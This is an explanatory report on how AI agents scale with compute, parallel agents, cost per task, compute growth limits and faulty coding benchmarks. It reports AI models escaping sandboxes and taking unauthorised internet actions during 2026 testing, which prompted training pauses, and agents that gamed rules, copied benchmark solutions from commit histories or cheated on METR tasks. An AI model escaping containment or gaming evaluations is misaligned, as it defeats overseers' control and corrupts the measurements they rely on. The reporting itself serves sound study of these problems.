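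On all five benchmarks, newer models benefited less from several short attempts in place of one long one. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, and Opus 4.6 also did worse on TerminalBench. These models can use a long run productively, so interrupting them wastes some of their work.

The measure also assumes that somebody can recognise the correct attempt. A benchmark does this with hidden tests, but a user must compare ten different changes to a program. Builder Daily's *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding* describes a way around this problem that Joongwon Kim, Wannan Yang and Kelvin Niu developed. Their system summarises the agent's hypotheses, progress and failures in each attempt. It then picks among the attempts by rounds of voting, or uses the lessons from them in new attempts. This raised Opus 4.5's score on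 SWE-bench Verified from 70.9% to 77.6%.

### What people do that repeated attempts cannot

Repeated attempts provide a baseline for judging how well an agent uses a long run. Suppose that one copy of an agent makes n independent attempts at an open-ended problem and keeps the best, while a second copy makes m attempts. Leaving ties aside, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best of all, so the first copy wins with probability n/(n + m). Its odds of winning are n to m. On the Elo scale, a lead of Δ points corresponds to odds of 10^(Δ/400) to 1, which gives

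Δ = 400 × log₁₀(n/m)

Making ten times as many attempts adds 400 points, and making twice as many adds 120. An agent's score therefore rises in a straight line when plotted against attempts on a logarithmic axis, even if the agent learns nothing from one attempt to the next. Only a score above that line shows that the agent is learning.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) applies this test to the AtCoder Heuristic Contests, in which programmers compete on optimisation problems that have no known perfect answer. Independent sampling produced the straight line. At larger budgets, agents either followed a straight line or fell below one, so each doubling added the same number of points or fewer. In the records of seven long contests, later doublings of contest time brought larger gains for both groups of human contestants. For one contest, the team scored agents and people on the same scale and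 aligned their times, and the people kept improving after the agents' scores had flattened. In three more contests, agents made their strongest gains early. The paper concludes that people keep learning from feedback over long periods, which a collection of independent attempts can't reproduce.

Contest time is a loose measure of human effort, since people may work harder near the deadline or hold back a good program until then. Sakana AI reports that its ALE-Agent came first among 804 human participants in one of these contests, using $1,300 of compute. OpenAI's model narrowly lost to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak at the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals, and a year later an OpenAI model beat the top human programmers there, as Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* recounts. Contest results depend on who is ahead at the deadline,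 so an agent may win a short contest even if its curve is flattening and an extra day or ten times the budget would add little.

### Thousands of agents at once

Naam extended the argument to very large groups of agents in October 2026. He disputes the expectation that millions of AI researchers working in parallel, Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", would produce rapid breakthroughs. Naam accepts that more agents speed up work, because they can handle separate problems at the same time. But he argues that they do much less to help a group solve harder problems, and that those gains often shrink quickly and may stop.

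Naam compares several kinds of diminishing returns. If output grows as input raised to the power 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input. At a power of 0.2 it takes 32 times, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. With logarithmic returns, every doubling of the number of agents adds the same fixed gain. Going from one agent to 10,000 takes about 13 doublings, and going from there to a billion takes about 17 more, so a billion agents would gain little more than twice as much as 10,000. He thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse. Models of rapid AI self-improvement are based on much higher returns. In the one by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling the effective amount of research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

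Naam says he has less experimental data than he would like and the pattern may change. The strongest apparent counterexample came a month before his essay. In September 2026, 10,000 OpenAI agents found that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in three dimensions. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, this settled one of the six Millennium Prize Problems still open, amid some controversy. OpenAI reports that the agents took about 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for one agent. MarketScale puts the output at 130 billion tokens, or 13 million per agent on average.

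The run does not show how much the number of agents contributed, because OpenAI also guided the agents and switched them to a better-trained model during the effort. OpenAI assigned groups of agents to different approaches, used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group, and passed them on. The group that found the solution had received such guidance. Separating these effects would require a comparison with 100 or 1,000 copies of the same model, given the same help. The run does show that a large group of agents can solve a very hard problem when they exchange partial results. The attempts in AISI's study were independent and could not do this.

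People disagree about whether software and AI research resemble this case. Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, argues that they do. He thinks AI research, like mathematics, contains many easy discoveries that a persistent and highly capable system can make. Epoch AI observes that how research is divided among workers may matter much more if automation makes the number of workers grow extremely fast. Past growth rates are then a poor guide, because human research teams never had to absorb such an increase. Large groups should be well suited to coding projects that split into separate parts with their own tests, but a single bug that nobody understands is harder to divide.

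### The budget at which people become cheaper

METR has compared the returns from spending on agents with the returns from spending on people. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would have achieved the same improvement. The agent gives better value below that budget and the person above it. The measure works only while agents' returns diminish faster than people's. METR says this is true of today's agents, which tend to achieve more than people on small budgets and less on large ones.

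The test case was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight processors. Contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors, who had spent an average of 24 hours on each of six improvements that together cut training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours per percentage point. After adding estimates from an AI model that examined every contribution, METR estimated 16 hours per 1% saved, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The hours needed per 1% stayed roughly steady while the training time halved.

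METR then gave six models up to $10,000 and up to five days each, starting from a version that took about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and the apparent improvements in their runs were random variation in the timings. The other four had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with an improvement of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. At METR's rate, a person with $10,000 would have achieved about 4%.

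The project's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and half of GPT-5.5's would be worth merging. He called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs", although he liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its data. Some changes exploited the rules, such as by stopping the training as soon as the loss touched the target. In an earlier review of the contest, METR (2026) found four official records that credited an AI agent alongside a person, all of them real improvements but none of them deep.

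The exact horizon depends heavily on what human work costs.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR may well have underestimated the human cost, since it left out earlier research that contributors drew on and the time they spent thinking and talking about ideas. One contributor put that background time at about 500 hours in a year. A higher human cost would make the agents look better. METR also tested agents alone, although a person who uses agents selectively should do at least as well as a person or an agent working alone. The Decoder adds that stronger models have appeared since. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 scored 30.2%, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8.

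METR explains the flattening curves by comparing an agent to an apple picker who can reach only the lower branches. The picker gathers apples quickly at first, but sending it back to the same tree, or sending an identical second picker, yields few more. If this is right, extra compute for existing agents eventually stops helping on each problem, and a better model makes it useful again because it can do work the old one couldn't. AISI's finding that newer models gain mainly by solving harder tasks is consistent with this explanation.

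### Price per token and price per finished task

The price of a finished task depends on more than the price of a token:

cost per finished task = (price per token × tokens per attempt + other costs) / success rate

Dividing by the success rate assumes that the user pays for failed attempts and can recognise a success. AISI notes that as tokens get cheaper, users can afford token budgets that were once too expensive. But users may respond by letting agents run longer, so the cost per task can stay the same or rise.

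McFadyen and colleagues list a limit of about $80 for AISI runs of up to 100 million tokens, which implies a rough current price of 80 cents per million tokens for the longest runs. At the minimums estimated above, the tokens to do an hour of human work would cost $1.20 to $3, or $2.40 to $6 if half the attempts failed. Both ranges are far below the $120 an hour that Toby Ord calculated for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks. The figures describe different situations, since AISI's minimum comes from the cheapest success by any of the agents it observed, while Ord looked at a single model working near the limit of its ability.

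AISI's exponents fit Redwood Research's reply to Ord, that costs have not risen relative to human wages, better than they fit Ord's claim that agents are becoming unaffordable. With an exponent of 1.0, the token cost per hour of human work stays the same however long the task is. With an exponent of 0.7, a task ten times as long takes about five times the tokens, so the cost per human hour halves. Longer tasks therefore don't make agents more expensive relative to people, once some model can do the work efficiently.

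Whether the price of a finished task falls from year to year depends on the task. If the cost of a fixed level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, as Epoch AI expects, a task that agents could already do should get much cheaper. But the longest tasks agents can do keep getting longer. If the time horizon doubles every four months, those tasks become eight times as long in a year and take 4.3 to 8 times the tokens. After accounting for the fall in cost, the price of one task at the limit would be 43% to 160% of its level a year earlier. The price per hour of human work would still fall at least fivefold. Ord's data suggest that the first successes at a new length cost much more than this calculation allows, because agents then need long, wasteful runs that AISI's minimum excludes.

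Costs other than tokens can also keep the price up. Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most of METR's NanoGPT runs, so even free tokens would have cut the cost of those runs by no more than about 30%. METR thinks, however, that a better harness would have run fewer experiments. A coding agent that needs hours of processor time to test its changes would face a similar limit. Cheaper tokens also do not reduce the cost of the human time spent checking its work.

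Evidence from inside the companies is mixed. Naam points out that, per researcher, OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Tokens per experiment thus rose about 78-fold, and token prices would have had to fall by the same factor to keep the token cost of an experiment level. Some of those tokens surely went to writing, analysis and code that the count of experiments leaves out, so the true rise in cost per useful result is probably smaller. On the benchmarks, by contrast, the newest models solved tasks with fewer output tokens than the oldest in four of AISI's six comparisons. Lower prices and more efficient models make a given task cheaper, but companies have used much of the saving to attempt more.

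## Whether compute can keep growing, and what a slowdown would cost

Training runs and long agent runs use the same stock of chips. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, but the computing power of AI chips sold has grown only 2.5-fold, so each new training run needs a larger share of that stock.

That share cannot grow for long. Josh You estimates that a pre-training run of 10²⁷ operations in 2025 would take half of OpenAI's processors for three months, which is an eighth of the company's computing for a year. If the largest run grew fivefold a year and OpenAI's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold, the run's share would double every year and reach all of the company's computing after three years. OpenAI could buy chips faster than the market grows, but not every developer can do that at once.

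### Chips, power, memory, money and time

Part of the past growth in compute came from reserves that companies can use only once. Second Thoughts points out that before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mostly for video games. Their factories could switch quickly to AI chips, but once they have switched, further growth requires new factories.

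The next large runs need many chips in one place. According to leaked data that Transformer cites, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The newer H100 is about three times as good, so a run 100 times larger would occupy about 800,000 H100s for the same period. You's estimate for a run of 10²⁷ operations is lower, at least 200,000 chips and probably more. In 2025, xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis was probably the only site large enough. Any other company would have had to link several data centres, which is less efficient.

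Power needs grow with the number of chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly 1,400 watts with its share of the servers, networking and cooling, so 800,000 of them would need about 1.1 gigawatts, the output of a large nuclear reactor. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory to hold part of the model and its intermediate results. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of this memory, so their output limits how many AI chips anyone can assemble. Memory also limits how large a model a linked group of chips can run efficiently. This matters for RL training because the model spends much of the run generating attempts.

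According to Second Thoughts, building a leading model costs billions of dollars, and only five companies have been able to afford it. In 2025, Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI data centres, Alphabet raised its capital spending plan to $85 billion, and OpenAI signed deals that could cost it more than $1 trillion. Growing compute fivefold each year would soon require more money than even these sums. If a dollar buys 40% more compute each year, spending on the largest run would have to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Four years after a $1 billion run, the largest run would cost about $160 billion, about twice the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record.

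The time it takes to build data centres also limits compute growth, even when money is available. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth in compute will slow because bigger projects have longer lead times, the delays between deciding to build and having working chips.

Compute was already short in 2026. Second Thoughts reports that Anthropic's services failed often, and that attempts to free up capacity accidentally made its coding agent worse at least three times, once for more than a month. xAI, which could not make use of Colossus, was handing the site to Anthropic. Serving customers takes up much of any new capacity, and one estimate cited by Transformer put inference at 44% of OpenAI's compute.

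### The training pauses of 2026

In August and September 2026, developers also held back training by choice, starting with OpenAI. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in RL training for models close to deployment. The company's largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August.

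Anthropic announced its own pause in some AI training at the end of August. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the pause to agents that took unauthorised action on the internet from testing environments. Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026). The pause affected only higher-risk RL environments and some cyber evaluations, and model development continued. Anthropic described the pause as lasting several weeks. The Indian Express lists two unreleased Anthropic models, one that finished training in August or September and another that finished in September or October.

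OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). On 1 October it resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models, but barred internet access (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Later that month, METR and Redwood Research described further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

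The longest delay applied to pre-training. Anthropic put off pre-training its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment, Dario Amodei wrote in an essay quoted in StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had already mentioned a postponement of more than a month to protect model weights in the filing for its public offering, according to UA.News' *Anthropic halted AI model training for over a month*. This is probably the same delay.

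These pauses set the trend back only slightly. If time horizons double every four months, six weeks is about a third of a doubling, and 11 days is less than a tenth. A company whose stock of chips grows fivefold a year also has about 20% more chips after six weeks, so it can make the delayed run larger. A delay of fixed length therefore postpones the trend by that length without changing the later rate of growth. Amodei has proposed blocking the training of models that reach certain capability thresholds until safety and security improve enough, which could slow growth for longer.

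### How much of past progress came from algorithms

How much a lasting slowdown in compute would slow AI progress depends on how much of past progress came from compute. In a newsletter essay, Epoch AI defines software progress as any improvement in algorithms or data that lets a developer reach the same ability with less training compute. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the factor saved.

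The essay collects published estimates of the yearly saving. Ho and colleagues estimated it at 3-fold in 2024 and 6-fold in a different study in 2025, and Aaron Scher's 2025 analysis found a median of 16-fold. The essay leans toward 10-fold, now that RL and other post-training matter more. The table's last column shows the share of growth in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, that would come from fivefold growth in actual compute.

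| Estimate | Yearly saving | Range given | Share from compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 59% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 47% |
| The essay's author | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 41% |
| Scher, 2025 | 16-fold | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 | 37% |

The ranges matter more than the central figures. Compute would account for 70% of the growth at a 2-fold saving and 29% at a 50-fold saving.

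The estimates differ partly because the data are sparse. Researchers need each model's training compute, ability and release date, but companies often keep the compute secret, and most benchmarks saturate before they can link old models to new ones. One method is to measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. With few models, a single pair can distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, used about a fifth of the training compute and performed about as well. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

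The other method fits a formula that links compute, ability and time, and the estimate depends on the formula chosen. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated 6-fold with their main approach, 20-fold with an ordinary regression and 10-fold with direct comparisons, whose individual results ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold. Their approach also assumed that every company's software was equally good at any given date. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, showed that this assumption could have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was.

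Nearly all the estimates also miss much of the progress in post-training, because companies publish so little about the compute they use for it. They also measure ability with benchmarks, which overstate progress if developers train with the benchmarks in mind. The essay still concludes that a several-fold yearly saving in compute is well supported, because different methods agree on that rough size and simple comparisons support it. For example, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did much better on a broad knowledge test, which implies a saving of 2- to 5-fold a year.

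### Better data, and gains that appear only at scale

A saving of 10-fold a year compounds to about a million-fold over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model. The two models' designs do not look different enough to explain a factor that large. Epoch AI's essay offers two explanations, with different implications for a slowdown.

The first is better training data. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that data produced most of the gain, as developers moved from raw web pages to filtered text and to synthetic text aimed at the skills they wanted. Companies spend billions of dollars on data, including RL environments. Developers can also distill a large model by training a smaller one on its output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and used about 3% of its training compute. But the 3% excludes the compute used to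 train the larger model, so distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities but doesn't create new ones. Some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress, so data may not explain all of it.

The other explanation is that some improvements save more compute as models get larger. The essay's evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al.), which compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same loss at 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. The saving therefore grew about 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase in compute.

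Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a saving of more than 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from two changes, the move to transformers and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data, and the other improvements add little. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so the 20,000-fold figure depends on extending the curve across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also did not cover better data or post-training.

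If compute savings grow with scale, slower growth in compute also slows what looks like algorithmic progress, but if they come from better data, developers can keep improving models of the same size. Epoch AI notes in an essay that abilities rose over the past year without much growth in training compute, which fits the data explanation better. But scale also matters for finding improvements, since a technique that works in a small experiment may fail in a large one. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said this happens often.

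### A model of a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from an extreme version of the link between compute and algorithms. In their model, algorithmic progress depends entirely on the compute available for experiments. Two equations describe it:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is the multiplier from better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F is the unknown function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. E is the compute used for experiments. A larger λ means extra experiments speed up progress more, and a larger β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster.

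Because ideas keep getting harder to find, a fixed amount of experimental compute produces slower and slower progress. When E grows at a steady rate, A settles into growing at λ/β times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experimental compute grow together, which gives

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here growth means the yearly change in a quantity's logarithm, and γ is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. They estimate γ at about 0.45 and use a λ/β of about 0.95, so a 1% increase in research compute eventually lengthens the horizon by about 0.9%. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon halves too.

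The result depends on five assumptions.

| Assumption | Reason for it | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| The horizon depends only on effective training compute | Horizon and compute have risen together | More inference compute per task |
| Experiments, not researchers, limit algorithmic progress | Plausible, and it simplifies the model | Research labour that grows much faster |
| Training and experimental compute grow together | Both are part of research spending | A shift of chips from one to the other |
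| Horizon and research compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025 | METR's horizons and OpenAI's spending | A change of pace within the period |
| The relation holds after 2025 | Tests on two model families | Diminishing returns at larger scale |

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in compute but were built with nearly the same methods. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. On logarithmic axes, horizon against training compute was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, though it flattened at the highest compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each model family and benchmark. The largest Llama models had used the same training text as the small ones, which wastes compute by Chinchilla's rule, and correcting for this raised the share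 explained to 95%. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive because it covers only two families and still shows some flattening.

### How long the delays would be

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which The Information reported in 2025. In the forecast, compute grows at about the old rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. Agents then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% success, they reach it seven years later than they would on the old trend. A different spending path would change these dates.

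A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them happens after it starts. If horizons double every four months for two years and every eight months after that, a milestone eight doublings away arrives after 40 months instead of 32. One that is twelve doublings away arrives after 72 months instead of 48, three times the delay. An agent's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so the same milestone is more doublings away at 80% reliability.

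Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed γ to fall as compute grows, the model fitted the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, and the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

The effect of a compute slowdown depends most on whether algorithmic progress slows too. Suppose that horizons now double every four months while compute grows fivefold a year. If compute instead grew 2.2-fold a year, its logarithmic growth rate would halve, since 2.2 is about the square root of 5. Under the proportional rule, horizons would then double every eight months. The table compares doubling times, in months, under this rule and in two cases where algorithms keep improving at a fixed rate regardless of compute growth.

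| Compute growth per year | Algorithms slow with compute | Algorithms still gain 3-fold a year | Algorithms still gain 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2.5-fold | 7.0 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| 2.2-fold | 8.0 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| 1.5-fold | 15.9 | 7.2 | 5.8 |

A horizon of 16 hours would have to double 3.4 times to reach a working month, about 167 hours. Agents would get there in 14 months on the present trend. If compute grew 2.2-fold a year, they would take 27 months under the proportional rule, or 17 months if algorithms kept gaining 10-fold a year. If growth in the largest runs slowed only to the rate of chip sales, 2.5-fold a year, the horizon would double every five to seven months or so.

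The worked example also doesn't fit the rule's assumption that each doubling of compute comes with a fixed number of horizon doublings. That number was about 0.9 when horizons doubled every seven months and compute grew fourfold a year, but it is 1.3 when horizons double every four months and compute grows fivefold. One possible reason is the move to reasoning models, which, as Epoch AI notes, came at about the same time as heavier RL training and more inference compute, which Whitfill and colleagues leave out of their measure. If these were one-time changes, the ratio may fall back, and a slowdown in compute would then coincide with the end of a temporary boost.

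### Whether AI research can make up for slower growth

Whitfill and colleagues assume that research labour, human or artificial, does not limit algorithmic progress. When they added human staff to the model, with OpenAI's headcount growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI labour could matter far more, since its supply can grow much faster than any company can hire.

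METR's study of Anthropic is the most direct test so far of the proportional rule, under which progress speeds up only if compute growth does. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's 1.9-fold speed-up. The size of the conflict with the rule is uncertain, because the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1- to 2.9-fold depending on the benchmark analysis, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The rule also counts compute for experiments, which may have grown faster than training compute.

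The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024. The pace of OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled once, in 2024, when agents were still too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled once, in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have benefited from large-scale RL training later than OpenAI did, with AI assistance playing a smaller part than METR thinks. If so, the assumption that AI does not speed up its own development could still hold, but the proportional rule would not, since a new training method would have raised the pace without faster growth in compute.

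If METR is right about the cause, the speed-up in research itself must be much larger than 1.9-fold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that software is only one of the two factors in effective compute, so software progress has to become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double while compute grows at its old rate. The 6-fold and 16-fold estimates of yearly savings imply nearly the same range, 2.9 and 2.6 times. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra calculates that if labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour has to become about four to nine times as productive, and more as easy ideas run out. Her estimate is roughly tenfold, with a wide margin of error.

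A slowdown in compute would still hurt a company whose researchers were mostly AI agents, because the agents run on chips. Suppose AI did all the research, so that the supply of labour grew in step with effective compute. With the values Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI, where labour has a weight of about two thirds, software efficiency would eventually grow 2.6 times as fast as compute on the logarithmic scale, compared with 0.95 times in their original model. Total progress would be nearly twice as fast as before but still proportional to the growth of compute, so halving that growth would still halve the pace. This is a rough extension of their model, and it uses values estimated from human researchers.

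Software progress would no longer depend on compute growth if returns to research were high enough. Epoch AI's essay puts the threshold at the point where doubling all past research effort more than doubles software efficiency. Above it, each round of improvement would supply enough extra AI labour to make the next round faster, even on a fixed stock of chips. Published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Many assume a saving of 3-fold a year, and using the 10-fold figure would raise them. But they also ignore gains that depend on larger training runs, and counting those would lower them. The essay argues that compute will probably prevent this self-accelerating progress, and gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within one year. It treats better training data as the most serious possible exception, because AI systems that build good RL environments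 might improve their successors without a larger run.

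## What saturated and faulty benchmarks can still show

Estimates of how much compute improves performance depend on benchmark scores, which can mislead in both directions. Progress looks slower than it is when the best models already solve nearly every task, when faulty tests reject correct work, or when a tight budget stops an agent partway through a long task. It looks faster than it is when a model has seen the solutions in training, passes a test without doing the work, or runs in a harness that its developer tuned for the benchmark.

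Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines many benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. In its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 3 September, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61. The company then revised the index twice in about a week, dropping a science test that the best models had saturated and adding harder tests of command-line work and office automation. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Astra scored 53 on the new version and Sol 47. Neither model had changed, but the old version had shown no difference between them. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had led Astra by five points on the old version and tied with it on the new one, so the choice of tests mattered as well as their difficulty. To limit memorisation, Artificial Analysis also raised the share of hidden tests from 20% to 45%.

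### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to repair it. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. The best model in the first trials solved about 2% of the problems, but some of the unsolved ones were unfair. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. The best score on this set reached 74.9% with GPT-5, then rose only to 80.9% over the six months to February 2026.

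That could reflect faults in the benchmark as well as diminishing returns. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One test imported a function by a name that the bug report never mentioned, so many valid fixes failed with an error. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, but its tests covered three that the original programmer had fixed together.

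If no model could pass those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the leading model was already within about three points of that. Anyone fitting a scaling curve to these scores would have concluded that returns to compute had nearly vanished, even if the models were still improving quickly.

OpenAI also found signs that scores were too high. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the problem statement did not ask for, but the model's reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which release had added it. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns about each problem. For some problems, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score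 had gained in six months. But GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by luck or skill, and earlier models may also have solved some.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, but scores kept rising and came close to 100%. Because so many of the benchmark's problems are faulty, scores that high suggest that models, probably working from memory, are passing tests that many correct fixes would fail. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark flawed. Epoch AI also upgraded its harness for the benchmark in February 2026, so a jump in its results around that date may not come from better models.

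### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. It has longer tasks, and OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs that models had memorised its answers. On its 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after an audit of those tasks.

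An automated filter read the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents that could run the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks. Separately, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, while others checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Some prompts omitted requirements or pointed the model toward the wrong behaviour.

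The table shows the highest score a model could reach if it failed every broken task.

| Benchmark and review | Tasks | Broken tasks | Highest score without them | Best score before the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, engineers | 500 | 82 | 84% | 80.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, agents and a researcher | 731 | 200 | 73% | 80.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, engineers | 731 | 249 | 66% | 80.3% |

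On SWE-Bench Pro, the best model beat both calculated limits, so it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count or 105 by the second. Loose tests explain only part of this, since they were the main fault in about 30 tasks by the first count and 69 by the second. In the others, the model may have guessed the missing details or found the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code.

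*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post, describes an independent audit of the full set that classified 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. The two audits agree more closely than their headline figures suggest, because OpenAI's two counts come to 23% and 25% when tasks whose main fault was a loose test are excluded.

Faulty tasks can't explain the rise from 23.3% to 80.3%, because they were faulty from the start. Much of the rise must have come from better models, and an unknown amount from memorising and copying. But the faults may explain why scores level off. When McFadyen and colleagues gave agents very large token budgets on 100 of these tasks, the success rate stopped rising at about 69%, close to the share of sound tasks in OpenAI's audit. The match could be a coincidence, since the share of broken tasks in their sample may differ from that in the full set.

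### Where METR's time horizons stop being reliable

METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable. Its suite has few tasks that long, and the results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much can depend on them. METR calculated three 50% horizons for the model because the model had cheated on some attempts. The last two columns give the success rates each horizon implies under METR's logistic formula with a β of 0.86.

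| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | Implied success on 8-hour tasks | Implied success on 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 57% | 43% |
| Left out | 71 hours | 87% | 78% |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Over 95% | Over 92% |

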